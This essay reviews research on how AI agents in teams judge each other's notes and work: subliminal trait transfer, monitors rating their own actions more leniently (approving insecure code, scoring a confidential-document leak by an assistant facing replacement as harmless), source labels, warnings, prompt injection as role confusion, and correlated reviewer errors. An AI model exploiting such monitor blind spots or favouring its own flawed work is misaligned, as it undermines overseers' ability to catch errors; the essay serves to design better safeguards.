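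All of these experiments used a single model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the effect works best within a single model. An instruction to love an animal shifts the model's internal activity in one direction, and training on the resulting text gives a copy of the model nearly the same shift. Other models represent concepts differently, so the same text does not reliably push them in the corresponding direction. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer between models is possible when the training text covers a broad range of topics, and *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the training data reduced such transfer only marginally.

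These effects come from training on thousands of examples, which changes a model's weights. Reading a paraphrased note doesn't change an agent's weights, and none of this work shows that it would give the agent the paraphraser's preferences. But if a developer later trains a model on the team's notes, a paraphraser with an unwanted bias could pass it on to that model through notes that look entirely accurate.

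### How foreign can a text become?

Even a paraphraser from another model family may write in a style that is familiar to the reader. Jiang and colleagues compared different models' responses to the same open-ended requests and found average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case, and two Qwen models independently wrote the same motto, word for word.

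Part of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs chosen without regard to their ideas scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither study compared the models with people, who also repeat each other. For example, four fifths of the models' metaphors for time involved a river, a comparison people have used since antiquity.

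A classifier can easily tell models apart even when their responses share many words, because it needs only a few consistent differences. Sun and colleagues found that the first token of a response was enough for about 50% accuracy. A reader that responds to a text's predictability would be affected by every token, and most of the tokens may be ordinary. Two responses by the same model scored 0.66 on average on a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1, and two by different models scored 0.50. By that measure, having a different model write the whole text reduces the overlap by only about a quarter. A paraphraser has less freedom than a model writing its own response, because it must keep the content. A sentence as short as "Deleting it is safe" has few faithful alternatives, and the reader could easily have written most of them itself.

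## Do source labels, warnings and fresh contexts make a model more critical?

A model judges a text more critically in a fresh context than when the same text appears as something it just said. Naming the text's author usually has a smaller effect and tends to shift trust in good and bad text alike. In one study, groups of agents that had read false information were more accurate when a one-sentence warning told them to check the information against their own knowledge. This check helps less when the reader shares the writer's mistake.

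### The same action in two places

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models as monitors, which rate the quality or risk of an action so that a developer can decide whether to allow it. They used four datasets:

- **Code correctness.** The model repairs a real software bug and rates how correct its repair is. The project's own tests show whether the repair works.
- **Code risk.** Comments planted in the code tempt the model to write something insecure. The researchers kept only the cases where it did so, then asked it to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the change.
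- **Harmful computer use.** The model rates the risk of actions in 200 prepared situations, such as phishing emails and fake technical support.
- **Leaks.** An assistant that handles company email, and faces replacement, can forward confidential documents to outsiders.

In the baseline format, the action appeared in a user's turn in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response. Khullar and colleagues call the more favourable ratings that the last two formats produce self-attribution bias.

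For code correctness, they measured how well the ratings separated working repairs from broken ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen working repair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{working}} > r_{\text{broken}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{working}} = r_{\text{broken}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. When GPT-5 rated its own repairs in a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99, which means it misordered about 1 pair in 100. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, or about 8 and 11 misordered pairs in 100.

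The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of broken repairs more than its ratings of working ones, which is the opposite of what a safeguard needs. Adding a point to every rating would have left the AUROC unchanged.

The effect on decisions could be large. In one setting, a monitor was five times more likely to approve an insecure change when the change appeared as its own work. Some ratings reversed. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

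### Why the place matters

The text is identical in each format, so neither its style nor a shared belief explains the difference well. GPT-5 distinguished its working repairs from its broken ones almost perfectly in a fresh context, so it could detect the faults.

Style may still help trigger the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's repairs, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats that presented the repairs as its own. Across pairs of models, the bias was strongest when the rater had actually written the action. Khullar and colleagues infer that models somehow recognise their own answers. Rewording a repair but leaving it in the model's own turn would show whether familiar wording is the cue.

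The bias could reverse when the models had not written the text. In a side experiment, the models rated the harmfulness of essays from other sources, and seven of the ten judged the essays more harshly when they were presented as the model's own. Gemma-3-27B was harsher by 2.42 points out of 10. A developer who tests a monitor only on stored examples from other sources could therefore miss the problem.

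These results apply quite directly to copies. In the previous-turn format, the researchers inserted a stored repair into the conversation, so the instance rating it was in effect a copy of the one that wrote it.

Stating who wrote the code had little effect. The researchers showed each model the same insecure code in a fresh context and told it that it had written the code itself, that another model had, or nothing about the author. A model's average ratings under these prompts typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an action works as a commitment that the model's later judgement tends to uphold. Telling a model that it wrote the code does not create this commitment.

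The researchers also found no consistent change in the bias when they varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code. This may be because the extra reasoning still takes place in a conversation where the model has already committed itself. Chen and colleagues did find that longer reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but their judges saw both answers in a new prompt.

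A simpler experiment shows the same tendency to keep an earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy, and then answered again. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%.

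Hiding the answer removed the stubbornness but left Gemma too easily swayed. Suppose a model is confident in its answer with probability $c$, and an adviser who is right with probability $a$ picks the other option. The chance that the model's answer is correct is then

$$\frac{c\,(1-a)}{c\,(1-a) + (1-c)\,a}$$

This is above one half only if $c$ is greater than $a$, so a model facing advice that is 70% accurate should keep any answer it is more than 70% sure of. With its first answer hidden, Gemma kept it at least half the time only when its confidence exceeded 96%. When the advice was only 50% accurate, the threshold was 77% instead of 50%. A fresh context can therefore make a model more critical of its own earlier work but still leave it too ready to believe a note that contradicts it.

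### Who the text is said to come from

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found a clearer effect of stated authorship than Khullar and colleagues did. Ten LLM judges rated sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. The prompt described each set as the judge's own selection or as another language model's, whether or not that was true. Judges rated the same set 0.43 points higher under the "own" label, and who had actually selected it made no detectable difference.

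The judges had also rated the sets without labels. Compared with those ratings, and averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points and the "another language model" label lowered them by about 0.28. The second figure is the relevant one for a safeguard that adds a label to unmarked notes. The drop varied widely between judges, from 0.52 for Qwen3.6-35B to no reliable change for Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

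The two studies disagree less than they seem to. On a scale from 1 to 7, a shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range, while half a point on a ten-point scale is about 5%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* repeated its test with research proposals and found an overall shift of only 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The "own" label even lowered the scores for feasibility.

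Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, gave eight models answers to 150 health questions, labelled as written by a human or by an AI. Every model trusted the same answers more when they were labelled as human-written. In the open-weight models whose internal signals they examined, the AI label also made the ratings less certain. In a parallel experiment with 40 people, the AI label led readers to look more at the answer itself, which is what a safeguard should achieve. The models gave the label more attention per token than the answer, though less so with the AI label. Sun and colleagues caution that such attention measurements do not establish what caused a rating.

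The size of the effect varies widely between studies. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a human label shifted 13 models' choices between literary passages by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, attributing a statement to a language model lowered agreement by less than 1% in the three models with the clearest effect. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more when the prompt named any source, human or AI. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues asked three models and 505 people to evaluate comments containing logical fallacies. People were more susceptible to fallacies with a human label, while the models' judgements stayed comparatively stable.

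Part of this variation may come from how the question was asked, because choosing between two passages is a more sensitive measure than rating them. The task probably matters too, since fallacies and security holes are objective faults and a literary passage has none to find. The studies used different models and designs, so this is only a plausible reading.

Developers also cannot rely on a model's explanation to tell whether a label has worked. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges ranked expert sources highest, followed by human, language model and unknown sources, but did not mention the source when explaining their verdicts. This ranking suggests that the label "source unknown" could lower trust more than "written by an AI".

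As with the warnings in Jalbert and colleagues' experiments, lower trust does not by itself mean better judgement. None of these label studies measured whether the reader checked anything.

### A warning about reliability

Becker and colleagues tested a more direct message in their debates between three copies of one model, where one or all had read a false passage. The researchers added one sentence to every agent's task instructions, warning that any extra information "may be unreliable or incorrect" and telling the agents to verify it against their own knowledge and the task before relying on it.

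When all three agents had read the false passage, the sentence improved accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. Accuracy rose by up to 0.18 when the agents voted and by up to 0.28 under "consensus", where the last speaker's answer counted. This recovered only part of the loss, since a false passage shared by all three lowered accuracy by 0.14 to 0.47. When only one agent had read the passage, the other two often outvoted it even without the sentence. The sentence then helped mainly on the commonsense questions, by at most 0.10.

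With a true passage or none at all, the sentence changed accuracy under voting by between −0.06 and +0.03, and none of these changes was statistically significant. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the warning is free. Suppose it really cost 0.06 on true notes and gained 0.18 on false ones. It would then pay off only if more than a quarter of all notes were false, because

$$0.25 \times 0.18 = 0.75 \times 0.06$$

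In a capable team, far fewer notes than that should be false.

During the discussion, this warning appeared above the false passage in each agent's prompt, much as people in the more successful human experiments were warned before they read the claims. It appeared again below the passage when the agents prepared their final answers and voted. The experiment did not compare the two positions. It also did not test the warning separately from the instruction to verify, whereas Jalbert and colleagues gave people only a warning.

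Adding a separate verifier agent never raised accuracy. The verifier read the finished debate, listed the claims that the task did not support and said whether each was plausible. With this list available, the other agents redid their final answers and voted. The list changed between 2% and 25% of final answers, and on moral questions it lowered the accuracy of two models by 0.07 and 0.08. Becker and colleagues attribute the failure to the verifier acting after the agents had already stated their solutions.

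That explanation fits the evidence that models defend what they have already said, but the experiment did not include an earlier verifier for comparison. The list may also have cast doubt on true background knowledge, since it covered every claim from outside the task. The researchers tried the verifier only with one misinformed agent, a setting where the warning sentence also had less room to improve results.

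Warnings do not work equally well on every model. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) planted an instruction in one agent of a team, telling it to favour or disadvantage a social group. They tried several defences, including a warning to be careful with suspicious messages. Most helped to some extent, but with Llama-3.1-8B only 3% to 6% of conversations ended without a stereotyped answer under every defence.

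A developer could also give the reader evidence about a source's reliability instead of a general warning. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests models on 324 scenarios in which a model decides whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. Every option has a stated price, so the best choice can be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios. The other six models often paid for checks that were not worth the price. Gemini 3.8 Flash checked in 26 of 32 scenarios where checking was a waste, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29.

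In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also supplied exact probabilities for the partner's reliability. These corrected some errors but introduced others, so exact numbers are not always better than a plain sentence.

Models checked too often in these scenarios, but they might still accept a note uncritically in the middle of a task, because the scenarios listed checking as an option and an agent at work has to think of it. A warning that names a check might work largely by adding that option.

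### Making outside text look different

Developers can also mark outside text throughout, for instance by putting the same unusual character between all its words. This is the closest equivalent to showing a model text in pale grey italics, since it changes only the form of the text. Unlike replacing words with synonyms, it adds no new meaning, but the model has to remove the marking correctly from file paths and commands.

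Marking is usually meant to help a model tell outside text from its instructions, so that it does not obey commands hidden in a web page. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by the role markers around it. A note that reads like the model's own reasoning could therefore keep some of its influence even inside a clearly labelled file, which is a reason to mark the text itself instead of only labelling it.

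Marking might weaken that influence by making the note look foreign. But doubting a claim is different from refusing a command. An outside source could reasonably report that "Deleting it is safe", and a model may still believe the sentence even if it knows it came from elsewhere.

### Presenting the deletion note

The three levers would change the running example in different ways:

| Lever | What the developer does | Effect on trust in sound notes | Leads to a check of the folder? |
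|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Shows the note as outside material in a new conversation | Probably small, since the bias mainly inflates ratings of bad work | Only if the reader thinks of it |
| Stated source | Adds "Another AI agent wrote this" | Probably lowers it slightly | Only if doubt prompts one |
| Stated reliability | Adds "This note may be wrong. List the folder's contents before deleting anything" | No significant loss in Becker and colleagues' votes with a similar warning | Yes, if the reader obeys |

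The reader already has the benefit of seeing the note outside its own turns, unless the developer has it continue the writer's conversation. But if the reader then proposes a deletion command and the developer asks in the same conversation whether the command is safe, the reader is rating its own action. A new instance that sees the command in a user's turn should judge it better.

Even that instance may approve the deletion, because nothing in the note or the command shows that the folder contains junctions. GPT-5, by contrast, could find the faults in its broken repairs because they were visible in the code.

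The wording of the warning matters for the same reason. Becker and colleagues instruct the model to check the note against its own knowledge, which would not help a copy that shares the writer's assumption. The warning therefore has to include an instruction to check the disk.

The reader doesn't need to know how reliable the writer is to decide whether that is worthwhile. A check pays off when

$$\text{chance that the note is wrong} \times \text{cost of a wrong deletion} > \text{cost of the check}$$

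If restoring the files would take ten hours and listing the folder takes one second, the check is worth making unless the chance of an error is below 1 in 36,000.

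## Does review by a different model catch what a copy would miss?

A different model catches some errors that a copy misses, but the benefit is limited because different models often make the same mistakes. In a controlled study with planted errors, adding another developer's model seems to have helped mostly because that model found more errors overall, and only slightly because it missed different ones. The errors of more capable models also tend to be more alike, even when different companies built the models.

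The writer's style will probably be less familiar to a different model, but that model will still share the writer's mistaken beliefs unless the two make different errors. That is far from certain, because developers train their models on much of the same public text.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share $p$ of all errors. Let $r$ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The share that both miss is

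$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 4% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6%. The first term is what both would miss by coincidence, and the second is what they miss because they are alike. An independent second reviewer would catch 80% of the errors that got past the first, but the correlated one catches only 32%.

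More reviewers of the same kind add little. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DIANOIA*, give a formula for the share of errors that $n$ equally good reviewers all miss:

$$P(\text{all miss}) = r\,p + (1-r)\,p^n$$

For two reviewers this equals the formula above. As $n$ grows, the second term vanishes but $r\,p$ remains. With $p = 0.2$, the results are:

| Reviewers | All miss, $r = 0$ | All miss, $r = 0.3$ | All miss, $r = 0.6$ |
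|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.6% | 12.3% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

When Yang and colleagues increased the number of reviewers in their system from one to three, its accuracy on short programming tasks rose only from 84.6% to 85.8%. They note that this gain is much smaller than the theory for independent reviewers predicts.

If a team averages its reviewers' scores, a more useful figure is the effective number of reviewers, meaning how many independent ones would be equally reliable:

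$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Ten reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent reviewers, and adding more can't raise that above 1.7. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, applied the formula behind these figures to an automatic checker that marked eight answers to the same question. The checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53, so its eight marks were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

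For panels of different judges, Xin cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes, because they made the same mistakes on the same items. The formula puts their correlation at about 0.44.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the average across pairs was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

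This rate matters because an error goes unnoticed when both models are wrong in the same way. If the reviewer reaches a different wrong answer, it can still object, and the disagreement may prompt a check.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. But models from different companies can also make the same errors. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

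*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement among 15 models. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Because the wrong models tended to agree, a majority vote was right on only 84.3% of the questions, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. The best single model did better than the vote, at 90.5%.

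### Have stronger models become more alike?

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance they would agree on the right answer for 64% of the questions and on the same wrong answer for 1.3%, or 65.3% in total. If they actually agree on 83%, $\kappa$ is 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also captures how confident the models are.

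Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. On Helm, each standard deviation increase in a model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement on wrong answers, more than twice the increase associated with two models coming from the same company.

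Question difficulty probably explains little of the trend. Strong models may fail only on hard questions with a tempting wrong answer, but Goel and colleagues found only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that later training may contribute.

Both studies compare stronger with weaker models available by early 2025, not successive generations, so they cannot show whether the best models of 2026 are more alike than their predecessors. More recently, Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, suggest that strong models fail together. They gave ten 2026 models 280 programming projects, each a chain of 20 requests. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 16% of the projects and all ten completed another 16%. If the failures had been independent, the researchers would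 have expected less than one project of either kind. But some projects are harder than others, so this does not show that the models share particular false beliefs.

### Judges favour models that err as they do

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge whether free-text answers from 39 models were right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve high marks. After they controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

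A judge model can favour related models even when style plays no part. Kim and colleagues simulated a judge that marks an answer as correct whenever it matches the judge's own choice. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because they often shared its errors. The calculation used only the chosen options, so wording could not affect the result. Agreement on substance may therefore explain part of the preference for same-family text that Żatuchin found.

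A smaller or older model from the same family may therefore catch little that a copy would miss. Using a model from another company helps somewhat on average, but a particular pair of models may still make nearly identical mistakes.

### Planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared same-model and cross-model review. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each containing five planted errors. New Claude sessions, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed them. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review, using the same prompt, together found 56.7% of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews together found 42.7%.

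This gain of 14 points has two possible sources. GPT-5.4 may miss different errors from Claude, or it may simply miss fewer. Song's counts make it possible to estimate how much each contributes. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found, so 65 escaped both. For reviewers with different miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

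Solving it for $r$ gives a correlation of about 0.31 between Claude and GPT-5.4, and of 0.36 to 0.49 between the two Claude reviews. The second figure is a range because it is unclear which of two other Claude sessions was the second review, the one that found 37 errors or the one that found 29.

If GPT-5.4 had found as many errors but been as correlated with Claude as another Claude session, the mixed pair would have found only about one to four percentage points fewer. The rest of its lead over two Claude sessions, ten points or more, comes from GPT-5.4 finding more errors than the second Claude session did. Song's other comparison supports this, since the mixed pair found only 4.1 points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, a gain that could be chance (confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3).

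The scoring may have put Claude at a disadvantage, because many of its reviews were in English and the automatic scorer compared them with Korean descriptions of the errors. The planted errors could bias the result in Claude's favor. According to Song's logs, Claude planted them itself, so it didn't believe them. A copy may spot such errors more easily than honest mistakes like the one in the deletion note, and a different model might have a larger advantage on those.

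The results also varied with the kind of text. On a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms, Claude did better than GPT-5.4 on programs (40.7% to 29.8%) but worse on tutorials (24.5% to 40.7%). Song gives no margins of error for these figures. If the pattern holds, review by a different model would be more useful for agents' written notes than for their code.

Different models also have different gaps in their knowledge, which can cause new false alarms. Song's automatic classification attributed 136 of the 1,995 false alarms in the cross-model reviews to a reviewer wrongly assuming that a tool or feature didn't exist. The reviewer in the running example could reject a sound note because it doesn't recognise a command.

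### Real mistakes in code

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that models had made themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Each solution then went to a copy of the model that wrote it and to the other model for review. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected version. Hidden tests determined whether the returned program worked.

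| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Final programs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | – | – | 71.6% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude | None | – | – | 91.4% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

A copy of Codex in a new conversation fixed nearly two thirds of Codex's faulty drafts, and Claude fixed five more. Claude may have done better simply because it is the stronger model. It solved 91.4% of the problems alone, so it could have replaced many faulty drafts with its own solutions. Claude's drafts are a better test of whether using a different model helps in itself, because there the outside reviewer, Codex, is the weaker model. Codex fixed three of the ten faulty drafts, the same number as a copy of Claude,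 and broke more of the working ones.

Ten drafts are too few to rule out a benefit. Xiang and colleagues also note that their design cannot separate the effect of which model reviews which from the effect of the models' difference in ability. A fairer test would pair two equally capable models that make different errors.

Cuadron and Gupta tested reviewers on harder mistakes. They collected 109 wrong implementations that each of their ten models had submitted as finished, and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed every implementation without knowing which model had written it, so nine tenths of the code each one reviewed came from other models.

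No model reviewed the code well. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models rejected more of the wrong code, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Reviewers told the wrong version from the correct one in only 4% to 19% of pairs. If a developer replaced a lenient reviewer with a strict one, the new model would mostly just reject more code, which the developer might mistake for an ability to find errors the old one had missed.

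Information from outside the models was more useful. When Cuadron and Gupta told an agent only that its work had failed verification and gave it one chance to fix the problem, the share of completed projects rose from 51% to 59%. The message came from hidden tests, which do not depend on any model's assumptions about the code.

### A panel that disagreed

In Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), *VIVA LA VIDA*, a panel of different models blocked proof attempts that a single reviewer would have approved. The researchers built a system to search for a proof on an open question in coding theory: how large a share of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase while one side still recovers the other's message. They ran the system three times, with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each writing the proofs in one run. Whenever the writing model claimed that a proof was complete, all three models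 reviewed it, and the system accepted it only if all three approved.

Twelve attempts reached the panel. Gemini approved three of them and called the argument in one "mathematically rigorous, complete". GPT-5.4 rejected all three. If Gemini had been the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution to an open problem three times.

Ten of the twelve attempts came from the run in which Gemini wrote the proofs and two from Claude's run, so at least one of Gemini's three approvals was for a proof by another instance of Gemini. Using a different model as reviewer is meant to guard against this.

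Twelve attempts at one problem are too few to estimate how often this would happen. No expert checked the three disputed proofs, so they are probably wrong, but this is not established. GPT-5.4 also rejected all twelve attempts, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well here. Xu and colleagues did not have the same model review each attempt more than once, and a second Gemini review might also have found the flaws.

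The panel was less varied than it appeared. In ten of the twelve cases, the system received no usable review from Claude and recorded the failure as a rejection. Because acceptance had to be unanimous, the panel could not have accepted even a correct proof in those cases, and nothing alerted the researchers. A team that relies on several models needs to record missing reviews separately from negative ones, or it may mistake a software fault for caution.

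### What a mixed team has to beat

Song states that choosing a different model does not guarantee uncorrelated errors. Even when errors become less correlated, the final decision may not improve. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) combined Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B on 250 questions. Mixing the models lowered the correlation between their correct answers by 0.175 but raised the accuracy of their vote by only 0.003. As with the questions on Colombian law, a panel can contain more right answers without choosing them more often.

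*PACE* proposes a stricter test of whether communication between models helps. Its baseline includes several models that answer separately and then vote, without reading each other's work. A gain by a communicating team counts only if the team beats a baseline with at least as much of the resources being compared, such as tokens or model calls. This control is needed because extra attempts help even without communication. Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer several times.

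*PACE* therefore lists models with different errors only as a possible source of gains from communication. Its own mixed-model test was exploratory and used two small models, so it does not rule out a benefit for stronger ones. Still, the result means that a developer should measure how much two models' errors overlap on the team's own tasks before relying on that benefit.

For the deletion note, such a baseline would mean asking a second model, without showing it the note, whether the folder is safe to delete. Neither the note's style nor its confidence could influence the answer. Disagreement between the models would give the developer a reason to inspect the folder, but the models could also agree and both be wrong. In *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), answers that two different models independently agreed on were right more than 75% of the time. Such agreement is useful evidence,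 but not enough to justify deleting files that nobody has looked at.

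## What do these measures cost in capability?

A warning sentence has almost no downside, but the other measures can do a team more harm than good. When a model rewrote complaints under instructions to keep every fact, one auditing model found potentially important changes in 3.3% of the rewrites and another found them in 11.7%. The techniques that corrected nearly all of one judge's biased choices also overturned about half or more of its justified ones. A second reviewer can nearly double the computation a step requires, and may perform worse than the copy it replaces. A measure that catches many errors is easily worth these drawbacks before an irreversible deletion, but seldom before a routine edit.

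### Lost meaning

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite complaints about banks in 36 styles, such as that of an older, college-educated writer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 then compared a sample of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites with the originals and flagged any change that could reasonably affect the outcome. The flagged changes mostly concerned amounts, certainty, responsibility and events. An exact comparison found different dollar amounts in 0.3% of rewrites and different years in 1.0%. Claude and GPT-5.2 each caught at least 98% of the texts in which facts had been deliberately changed, but they flagged the same rewrite in only 1.8% of cases, so the rate of subtler changes is uncertain.

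Priest also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite complaints in one plain, neutral style, which is closer to what a paraphraser would do to a team's notes. At least one auditor flagged 6.5% of these texts, and both flagged 0.2%.

A rewrite can also change the reader's decision without changing any facts. Three systems decided whether each complaint deserved money, and two versions of the same complaint got different answers 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. In the audited sample, excluding every rewrite with a flagged change lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate only from 5.0% to 4.7%. Some of these differences are noise, since GPT-4o-mini changed 2.8% of its decisions when given the same text again.

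In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. The rewrites kept 75% to 90% of the numbers on average, depending on the model, but this counts the third of abstracts that contain no numbers as perfect. Without those abstracts, the range is roughly 63% to 86%. The test was harsh, because the models first reduced each abstract to bullet points and then expanded them, and because a number in a new form, such as 37% for 0.37, counted as lost. Two people who read a sample also found missing method names, invented procedures and dropped hedges, the kind of error that would turn "probably safe to delete" into "safe to delete".

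A developer can have another model screen the paraphrases. In Gisler and colleagues' experiments, the screening model rejected 13% to 16% of paraphrases of neutral sentences, and a second screener rejected only about 2% of the rest. The rejection rate depends heavily on the material. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), human reviewers accepted between 33% and 92% of paraphrases, depending on the type of rewording and the model. Some of the rejected paraphrases were merely awkward, such as one in which a character tried to "pacify" someone "down".

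### Why agents' messages are fragile

An agent may act on a message literally, so small changes in wording matter more than they do in text written for people. A person can usually work out which folder "the former test directory" means, but a command needs the exact path, and a slightly wrong path may belong to a different folder. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) includes a prompt for condensing an agent's history that tells the model to copy file paths, identifiers, hashes and web addresses exactly. A program could enforce this more strictly by replacing each such string with a placeholder before the paraphrase and restoring it afterwards.

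Placeholders don't protect the force of an instruction. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied messages that contained both private facts and rules about who could see them. On a scale where 1 means every rule survived word for word, ordinary summaries scored about 0.80 and 25-word summaries about 0.57, while the facts survived almost completely. Models revealed the private information in 38% to 73% of cases when the restriction was vague, such as "use discretion", and in less than 15% when it was explicit. A paraphraser could therefore do harm by softening "do not mention this", even if it keeps the rule.

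*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in rules about actions. A reviewing agent correctly noticed that a task lacked a required approval, and a second agent saw only a handoff message about it. After light summarising, 25% of the messages no longer presented the problem as a reason to stop, though no agent took a forbidden action. After a normal handoff, none of the messages presented it as a reason to stop, and agents took forbidden actions in 54.2% of cases. In a related test, adding an explicit stop label cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while restating only the unmet condition left them at 73.4%. A developer can apply this by preventing the paraphraser from changing stop labels.

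Real coding sessions show similar losses. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 sessions and found that automatic summaries dropped 19% of the users' constraints and 36.8% of the statements about what was outside the task. The second group includes instructions to leave live files alone, like the one in TechRadar's story.

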